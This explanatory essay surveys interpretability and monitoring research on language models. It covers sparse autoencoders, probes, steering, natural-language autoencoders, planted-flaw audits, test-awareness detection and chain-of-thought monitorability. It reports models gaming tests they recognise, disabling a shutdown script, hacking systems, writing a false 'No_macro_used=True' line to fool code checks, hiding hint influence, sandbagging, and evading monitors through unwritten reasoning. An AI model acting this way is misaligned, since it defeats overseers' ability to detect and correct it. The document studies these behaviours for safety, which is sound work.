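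The graph describes the same kind of readable stand-in that the researchers used to study how the model adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, explains how to build it. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce what the model's multi-layer perceptrons do, using features in place of neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features across all the layers. The stand-in reuses the original model's attention patterns instead of replacing the attention layers, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Where the stand-in's activations differ from the original's, the researchers add uninterpretable "error nodes" to make up the difference.

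Each remaining node in the graph is a feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature raises or lowers another. The researchers delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both then activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use both reasoning and a memorised shortcut.

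As with the sum, the researchers checked the graph by changing features in the real model:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

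The researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. This last test is the most persuasive, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento". They also chose their groups and labels before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results.

These tests show that the path through Texas exists and matters, but they can't show that no other path matters, and safety depends on that kind of negative claim. Lindsey and colleagues write that even in simple contexts, a faithful description of the mechanism would need an overwhelmingly large graph. They think their method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety. If they found nothing wrong with a model, they would treat that as only "a very modest update" against the model being dangerous.

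### What the features leave out

Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder misses by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and seeing how much worse the model performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when this was done to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Anyone relying on those features would have been studying a much weaker model than the one people were using.

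Other researchers could predict much of the error from the original activations, so it isn't random noise. This suggests that autoencoders systematically miss certain kinds of structure. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but require more compute, and a dictionary so large that every piece of text had its own feature would explain nothing.

The features also depend on researchers' choices. A larger dictionary may split one feature for cats into separate features for Siamese cats, Persians and Maine Coons. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. This counts against the idea that features are the basic units of a network's computation, because those units shouldn't change with the text researchers use to look for them.

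Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Problems arise at the first step because researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Even a perfect list of features would leave much of the mechanism unexplained, because features describe activations, whereas the mechanism that produces the activations is in the weights.

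Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell how well an autoencoder has recovered them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead tests autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. They accounted for 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. This weakens one of the encouraging results from Claude 3 Sonnet, where autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance. The 9% figure may not apply to language models, because their activations may differ from the artificial data.

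The same study also used real activations to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns stayed fixed at random values. The features in the partly random versions were about as interpretable. An easily labelled feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned a concept the model uses.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

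In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders, a method they had invested in heavily, could do a useful job better than simpler tools. They reasoned that if the features these autoencoders find matched the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few features should pick up what matters and ignore accidents of the training data, and so work well on unfamiliar prompts.

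The task was to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, had a harmful purpose. The researchers made this harder by adding jailbreaks (passages meant to trick a model into complying) to harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

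The experiment compared an ordinary linear probe, which reads the activations directly, with probes that could use only the autoencoder's features. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

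No single feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about twenty features fit it and did well on the validation prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same elsewhere. Autoencoders occasionally outperformed simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted autoencoders to do better, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare them with.

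The autoencoders did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature for question marks was among those that best separated the two kinds of prompt. The team removed this clue, which probably helped the ordinary probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler methods.

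Smith and colleagues cut back their basic research on autoencoders. By December 2025 the team no longer aimed to understand models completely, for reasons Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputes what the test shows. He argues that even an autoencoder that split activations into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, might not beat an ordinary probe at this job. A commenter in the same discussion suggests this is because the model's own concept might be "schmarmful", which almost always matches what people call harmful. An autoencoder that found "schmarmful" would score worse on a benchmark built from human labels, but it might better predict what the model will do. The commenter would prefer to test whether features can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

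This is a good objection to the main comparison, but it doesn't apply to all of the team's results. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations, which let it use every feature at once. On unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the autoencoder's extra training. The features therefore lacked some of the model's information about harmful intent. The loss is small, but a complete decomposition would have lost nothing, and harmful intent is the kind of concept an auditor would care about.

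Marks accepts that people who hoped for "enumerative safety", meaning safety through an exhaustive and accurate account of a model, should probably change their views a lot. He did not share that hope, and he thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

### Leo Gao's defence of the ambitious aim

The failures of sparse autoencoders don't prove that complete understanding is impossible. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) by comparing it to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values, rerun the program and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to see what the program is doing and discover several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks that understanding a model's mechanism would help in the same way when the model's behaviour fits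 more than one explanation, for instance when it may be scheming.

His other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from today's. Developers who know only that a safety method has worked so far may get no warning before it stops working, and they have a better chance of predicting this if they know why the method works.

Gao also thinks that the field can measure its progress. Researchers can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature will be active, putting the predicted activations into the model, and seeing whether the model performs as well as before. They can test a circuit by disrupting everything it supposedly doesn't need. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao and his colleagues can devise. He takes this to mean that the field has demanding targets to work towards, though a sceptic could take it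 as a sign of how far away the goal is.

He cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model works out which of two names should complete a sentence. Their circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the multi-layer perceptrons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But part of the gain comes from using models that are easier to explain, because the team trained new ones with unusually few connections, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model.

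Gao's next target is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018 with about 117 million parameters. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Even success with GPT-1 would leave researchers very far from understanding the largest models, though Gao hopes that patterns found in small models will recur in bigger ones and make them easier to study.

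### Could anyone understand a whole model?

One commenter on Gao's essay argues that nobody could understand a model in full, because a model learns more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Unlimited time to answer a single question about the model wouldn't solve this, because being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network.

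Researchers could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty. The commenter was once more hopeful about this, but networks often compensate when researchers disable a component, so a component can matter even if removing it seems to change nothing. The commenter also sees little reason to call the project ambitious if researchers settle for good but incomplete evidence. However, the commenter likes most of the research that Gao recommends and wants it to continue.

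The objection is convincing if full understanding means knowing everything in a model, but safety may require less. An auditor who wants to show that a loan model ignores religion doesn't need to know everything the model has learned about churches, only that none of it affects the model's decisions. It is an open question whether anyone can show that without examining nearly everything else in the model, and much of the case for seeking full understanding depends on the answer.

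Another commenter gives a reason to keep trying to understand models in full. Less ambitious methods generally find some internal sign of bad behaviour, then select or train models to show less of it. That selection or training also rewards models that behave just as badly without showing the sign. A deeper understanding would let developers find the cause and correct it there, and might be harder for a model to evade. The commenter would judge research by where it could lead in ten years, perhaps with AI doing much of the work.

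That may be too slow. However, Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the field, writes in *on optimism for interpretability* that it believes researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Handing the work to AI could speed it up, but people would then need a way to check explanations written by systems they do not yet understand.

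## The view that internal readings should answer specific safety questions

On this view, researchers should use whatever evidence from inside a model answers a specific safety question, even if they understand little else about the model. A company about to release a model can't wait ten years for a complete account of how it works. It has narrower questions, such as whether the model detects when people are testing it, or why it answered an English question in Russian. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now give priority to questions like these.

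*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the DeepMind team's case for this approach, opens with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's activations differed between one prompt that described a test and one that described a conversation with a real user. When they reran the tests while subtracting that difference from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

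The researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders, which people in the field had worked on for years, did no better than this one subtraction.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda and colleagues gave up on complete reverse-engineering partly because models had changed, and researchers could now study scheming and test awareness in real models instead of only speculating about them. They were also disappointed by the progress toward complete reverse-engineering. The errors of sparse autoencoders persisted, and models had begun using long chains of thought and outside tools, which made their computation harder to trace.

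They still consider full reverse-engineering one bet among several, but they think most additional researchers would do more good elsewhere. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. That view may be too pessimistic. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that most neurons in large language models have one main function, which would make networks much easier to read. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but in some ways overstated.

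The DeepMind team now starts with a goal that would help the arrival of very powerful AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. It then picks a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. Examples include suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would change the researchers' minds about whether they had made progress.

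The team thinks it wasted much of 2024 because it lacked such proxy tasks. It kept improving how closely autoencoders rebuilt activations, but nobody could say how useful a given improvement was. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but it aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

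It also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving a series of maths problems that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and models sometimes did this even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown. Tools for studying the internals of such a large model were expensive, so the researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that Gemini was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This result fits confusion better than a drive for self-preservation, although a model that wanted to look obedient would also comply once the instruction was unmistakable.

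### Anthropic's reasons

Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December. His team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of networks, but it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have seriously misbehaved, attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions their developers had disallowed. Somebody has to work out why and explain it to the public. The team therefore concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

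The two teams disagree somewhat about proxy tasks. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds them useful for checking a result at the end but is wary of focusing on them earlier. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several methods completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone in a test where other interventions did. A team that aimed only to reduce talk of tests might have stopped once the model no longer mentioned them.

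### What a probe can detect

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan model registers an applicant's religion. An auditor could build a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. To choose the weights, the auditor runs some applications that mention a religion and some that don't, and records the activations at one layer. Here are invented figures for a layer with only three neurons:

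| Application | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, mentions a religion | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B, mentions a religion | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C, doesn't | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D, doesn't | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

No cutoff on any single neuron separates the two groups. But the average for A and B is (2, 2, 3), the average for C and D is (1, 1, 3), and the difference between them is (1, 1, 0). If the auditor uses this difference as the weights, the probe adds the first two neurons and ignores the third. A and B score 4, while C and D score 2, so a cutoff of 3 separates them. A new application with activations (2.5, 1.2, 3) scores 3.7, so the probe flags it.

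Real probes have thousands of weights, and an algorithm usually fits them to many labelled examples. Running a probe still takes so little compute that a developer could do it on every token a model produces.

The result depends on the auditor's examples. If every religious applicant in the sample was also self-employed, the probe might detect self-employment instead of religion. Even a perfect probe would only show that the activations contain information about religion. A loan model that treated all faiths alike would still have to process the word "Hindu", so the probe might flag that model too.

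### How steering changes behaviour

Steering can test whether the model uses what the probe detects. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction and α sets how much of v to add. The auditor already has a direction for religion, (1, 1, 0). With α = −1, the activations for application A change from (3, 1, 4) to (2, 0, 4), and its probe score falls from 4 to 2, the same as for an application that mentions no religion. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations.

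If the model's verdicts change when the auditor subtracts the direction associated with religion across many applications, something along that direction affects them. If they don't change, the model may not be using religion, or it may also store the information in a form the subtraction didn't remove.

Adding almost any large enough vector to a model's activations will disturb the model, so researchers often compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same size. They also check that the model still writes coherently. When Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, vectors about a tenth as long as a typical activation vector generally left its answers coherent.

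Side effects also complicate the result for Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting the "test" direction might have made the model less cautious in general, and caution may be part of why it originally passed. Nanda and colleagues regard ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this work. The 8% figure is good evidence that the original 0% was too reassuring, but it doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users.

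### Turning activations into sentences

Probes and steering work best when researchers already know which concept they are interested in, but an auditor with a puzzling transcript often doesn't know this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this situation, the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation vector (the full list of activations at one layer and one token) in ordinary sentences.

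It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Anthropic's researchers train them as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes notes on what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbalizer practises producing these notes from the model's activations, and the reconstructor practises the reverse.
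2. The researchers take new activations h from the model. The verbalizer describes them, and the reconstructor produces a rebuilt version, ĥ, from each description.
3. They measure the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild more accurately.
4. They repeat the last two steps many times.

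The researchers score the rebuilding on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The practice stage typically gets the pair to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished versions in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every vector. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A developer could run a probe all the time and use the autoencoder only on transcripts that already look suspicious.

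### Why good rebuilding doesn't make a description true

Training rewards the verbalizer for helping the reconstructor, whether or not what it writes is true. The two could therefore develop a private code. If both used "chocolate" to mean deceit, for example, the reconstruction could be excellent while the description misled a human reader. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text became gibberish as reconstruction improved. To look for a code in later versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

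Invented details are a more common problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. A description can help the reconstructor by getting the general subject right, and adding a wrong title does little harm to the reconstruction. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to determine whether any one claim was true.

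The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports accuracy of about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens.

Readers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they can't check a claim about what the model believed that way. The verbalizer is a language model, so it might infer a thought that would fit the situation and report it, even if the activation contained no such thought. It also learned its style from notes written by another model, which was prompted to imagine what a language model might be thinking. The researchers admit that this prompt "leads the witness". A description that reads like an inner monologue is therefore not evidence that the model has one.

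They have better evidence from editing the descriptions. In one experiment, the system prompt hinted that Claude Opus 4.6 would earn a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and used the difference to steer the model at a single token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered in a random direction. The edit only changed whether even numbers were good or bad, so the descriptions had apparently captured something the model's choice depended on. The effect may be fragile, because the model's original preference for even numbers didn't seem to appear when the researchers used Anthropic's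 public interface.

### Words in the middle layers

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it did. Anthropic describes what they found as a mental workspace in Claude containing thoughts that don't appear in its output.

Researchers read a model's internal representations with a "Jacobian lens". A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed linear map for each layer, which researchers use to read that layer's activations as words. If a model was working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" in a middle layer even though the model never wrote it.

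A fixed map is much less able than a verbalizer to produce a plausible but false account. It can still give poor readings, because some positions add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, fits a separate map to each, and largely discards the groups that give bad readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Better averaging would not help with a fault that has no corresponding word.

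### The search for a planted objective

Marks and colleagues ran Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which teams searched a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for a planted flaw. Lindsey and colleagues had examined the same version's attempts to score highly with flawed reward models.

The model's training had two stages. In the first, the model read invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which claimed that reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

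Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that the investigators succeeded in three of four trials. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data. An investigator who can search the training data for the fictional paper has much less need to look inside the model.

For their version of the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the investigator. They varied its combination of tools between runs, including conversation with the model, a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and a search of the training data. To succeed, the agent had to find the root cause, which was that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

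According to The Decoder, agents with the natural language autoencoder but no training data succeeded in 12% of runs. Agents with only conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. When agents could search only the first-stage documents, they often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed, such as adding chocolate, to the flaws in reward models.

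Even the 12% may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a relevant feature. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. Someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose.

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A sandbagging model could hide a dangerous ability by scoring as low as a model that lacks it. Internal evidence could help if it distinguished the two, but asking questions about a model's activations isn't always reliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer such questions, simple changes of wording shifted the scores by about 10%, including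 on a test about sandbagging.

### Does Claude Opus 4.6 know when it is being tested?

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. One test gives the model information that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and never suggested that the situation might be artificial, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

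The researchers applied the same method to seven alignment tests and nine ability tests. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the autoencoder describe the activations at each one. An AI grader judged whether each description indicated that the model was aware of a test, and one positive judgement was enough to count the whole transcript as test-aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

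In 10 of the 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model was aware of being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The blackmail test was the only one in which the model voiced this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts.

A threshold of 5% is low for this way of counting. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) even when no awareness existed. In a comparison group of 50 transcripts from Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. That is a rate of 4%, but such a small sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

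The experiments that changed the model's situation are more convincing. The researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from awareness of tests on six evaluations, and the internal signs became more or less common as expected on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts for eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. The signs became less common or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

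The method also missed awareness that the model had stated openly. On the blackmail test, internal signs of awareness were less common than explicit statements of it, partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. But even some tokens right next to an explicit mention of a test had descriptions that showed no awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

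### Explaining real failures

After an incident, people want to know why the model did what it did. Lindsey says that Anthropic's investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove the decision. In 2026 his team helped investigate several cybersecurity incidents, including one during testing by the UK AISI.

The answers matter politically as well as technically. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin. One item is a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking people were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin says the company later walked this back. A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached a real system, but not whether the model knew the system was real or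 would have attacked it even if it had known. Internal readings could help answer both questions.

Anthropic's audits before release give detailed examples of what such readings can add. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions and this test led them to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They confirmed this by finding examples in the training data.

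In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the original question, which suggests it had worked out the answer before it used the tool.

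A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to explain innocently. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written output contained no reasoning about a grader, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations did, and one referred to the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anyone reading the code could have seen that the line was false. The descriptions added a claim about motive, which is the kind of claim researchers find hardest to verify.

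### Objections, and the trouble with planted faults

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work on model internals is slow and expensive but now has to compete with methods that are neither, so the research that survives is whatever wins that comparison, even if it doesn't help anyone understand how models work. By this standard, natural language autoencoders are a poor compromise, because researchers can't tell which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may invent the thinking they want to monitor.

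This criticism is strongest when a description is the only evidence, as with Mythos Preview's motive. It is weaker for the Russian answers, where the description led researchers to something they could check.

A commenter on the DeepMind team's essay objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and might have dropped the work if they had needed a plan to produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would be useful in two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives by then. The strength of the comparison with Newton therefore depends partly on how soon such AI arrives.

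The most serious limit is that researchers usually have to plant a fault to know the right answer, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Nanda and colleagues warn that specially constructed models are so artificial that investigators may end up studying quirks that don't occur elsewhere. The model in the 2025 audit was trained on documents that described its flaw in plain English, so it had learned words for the flaw that a verbalizer could pick up. A flaw that emerged gradually during reinforcement learning might have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if other internal methods can detect it.

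Natural faults are more realistic, but researchers usually have no known cause to check their explanations against. For example, they have no way to confirm what Opus 4.6 believed during the blackmail test. The Russian answers are a rare case of a natural fault whose cause researchers could confirm, but that fault was visible in the model's output.

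## The view that written reasoning should be kept readable

Reasoning models write much of their thinking in ordinary language, so people can learn something about it without decoding activations. When Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know why Gemini was disabling a shutdown script, they found a likely answer by reading its chain of thought. Some researchers think the urgent job is to keep that text readable, because developers could lose that readability through routine decisions about how they build and train models.

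*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025, revised December 2025) argues that written reasoning should be kept readable. Its 41 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They want developers to run monitors that read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, so that someone can block the action or investigate.

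Supporters of this view have a reason to expect written reasoning to reveal misbehavior. Reinforcement learning mainly rewards final answers, so a model can write things in its reasoning that would lower its score if they appeared in the answer. When models exploit a flaw in their reward or follow instructions planted on a web page, they often write in their reasoning that they are doing so, in lines as blunt as "Let's hack".

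### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might put its reasoning into text. Some tasks it can't do otherwise, and on the rest it tends to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to.

An overseer can conclude more from a clean record if the model needs to write out its reasoning than if it only tends to. Suppose a certain kind of sabotage takes so much planning that a model can't do it without writing. Readable text with no planning in it is then good evidence that the model isn't planning sabotage. If the model could do the planning in its activations, the same text would be much weaker evidence. A tendency to write out reasoning is also easier to lose than a need to. A model might stop writing down its intentions once it learns that someone reads them, or a developer might penalise long chains of thought to save money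 and so teach the model to skip steps.

Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms probably require extended reasoning, especially those that require an AI to plan ahead and avoid detection, such as copying its own weights out of the company that runs it. The argument matters to longtermists because they worry most about this sort of harm. But Korbak and colleagues call the question open, and they expect that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. They also can't tell how much monitors have succeeded so far because models need to write out their reasoning, and how much because models tend to do so anyway.

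### Counting serial steps

The claim that models need to write rests on how a Transformer works. During one pass through the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention lets a layer draw on earlier words, but only on what lower layers computed for them. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass.

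Count each layer as one step. A 60-layer Transformer can then take at most 60 steps in a row before it writes a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain is

60 layers × 1,000 tokens = 60,000 steps.

Each layer does an enormous number of calculations in parallel, so 60 steps can achieve a lot. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, got from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single pass. But without writing out its steps, the model can't do a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before, and a detailed plan to deceive its developers might require one.

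Counting layers is crude because people can disagree about what a layer is. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count simple operations that have to happen one after another, each taking at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the first two pairs can be added at the same time. They define a network's depth as the smallest such count among all reasonably sized circuits that compute the same function. "Opaque serial depth" is the greatest depth between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next.

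Finding the smallest circuit is generally impractical, so they calculate upper bounds. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂(T),

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer prompt gives the model hardly any more room for silent serial reasoning. In a recurrent network, which passes activations along from one token to the next, the bound would grow in proportion to the length of the text. These numbers are more useful for comparing designs than for judging what a given model could hide, because nobody knows how many of the 11,662 steps a model could put to work on a secret plan.

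The calculation also assumes that the written tokens are readable. The architecture forces information through the text, but a model could in principle use English words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues therefore also rely on the way language models are trained. The models first learn from human writing, and in practice this leaves them using words much as people do. That could change if training changes, and a measure can easily miss it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts text as a readable break if it has its roots in natural language, even after reinforcement learning. Its measure would therefore miss a slow drift into gibberish, though it can register a new architecture.

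### Anthropic's hint experiment

Even readable reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often left out the hint and made up false justifications for the wrong answer.

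A monitor that relied on models to mention such influences would have missed most of them. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat the chain of thought as a full account of a decision. The exact percentages are less reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek R1 and found that the model acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of influenced answers, nearly double the earlier rate. But the hints were more explicit, the AI judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgment, and the model may have been updated in between. A rate that can change this much with the hints and the judge is weak evidence of how often a model would acknowledge an influence in ordinary use. Even so, about one in four influenced answers did not acknowledge the hint.

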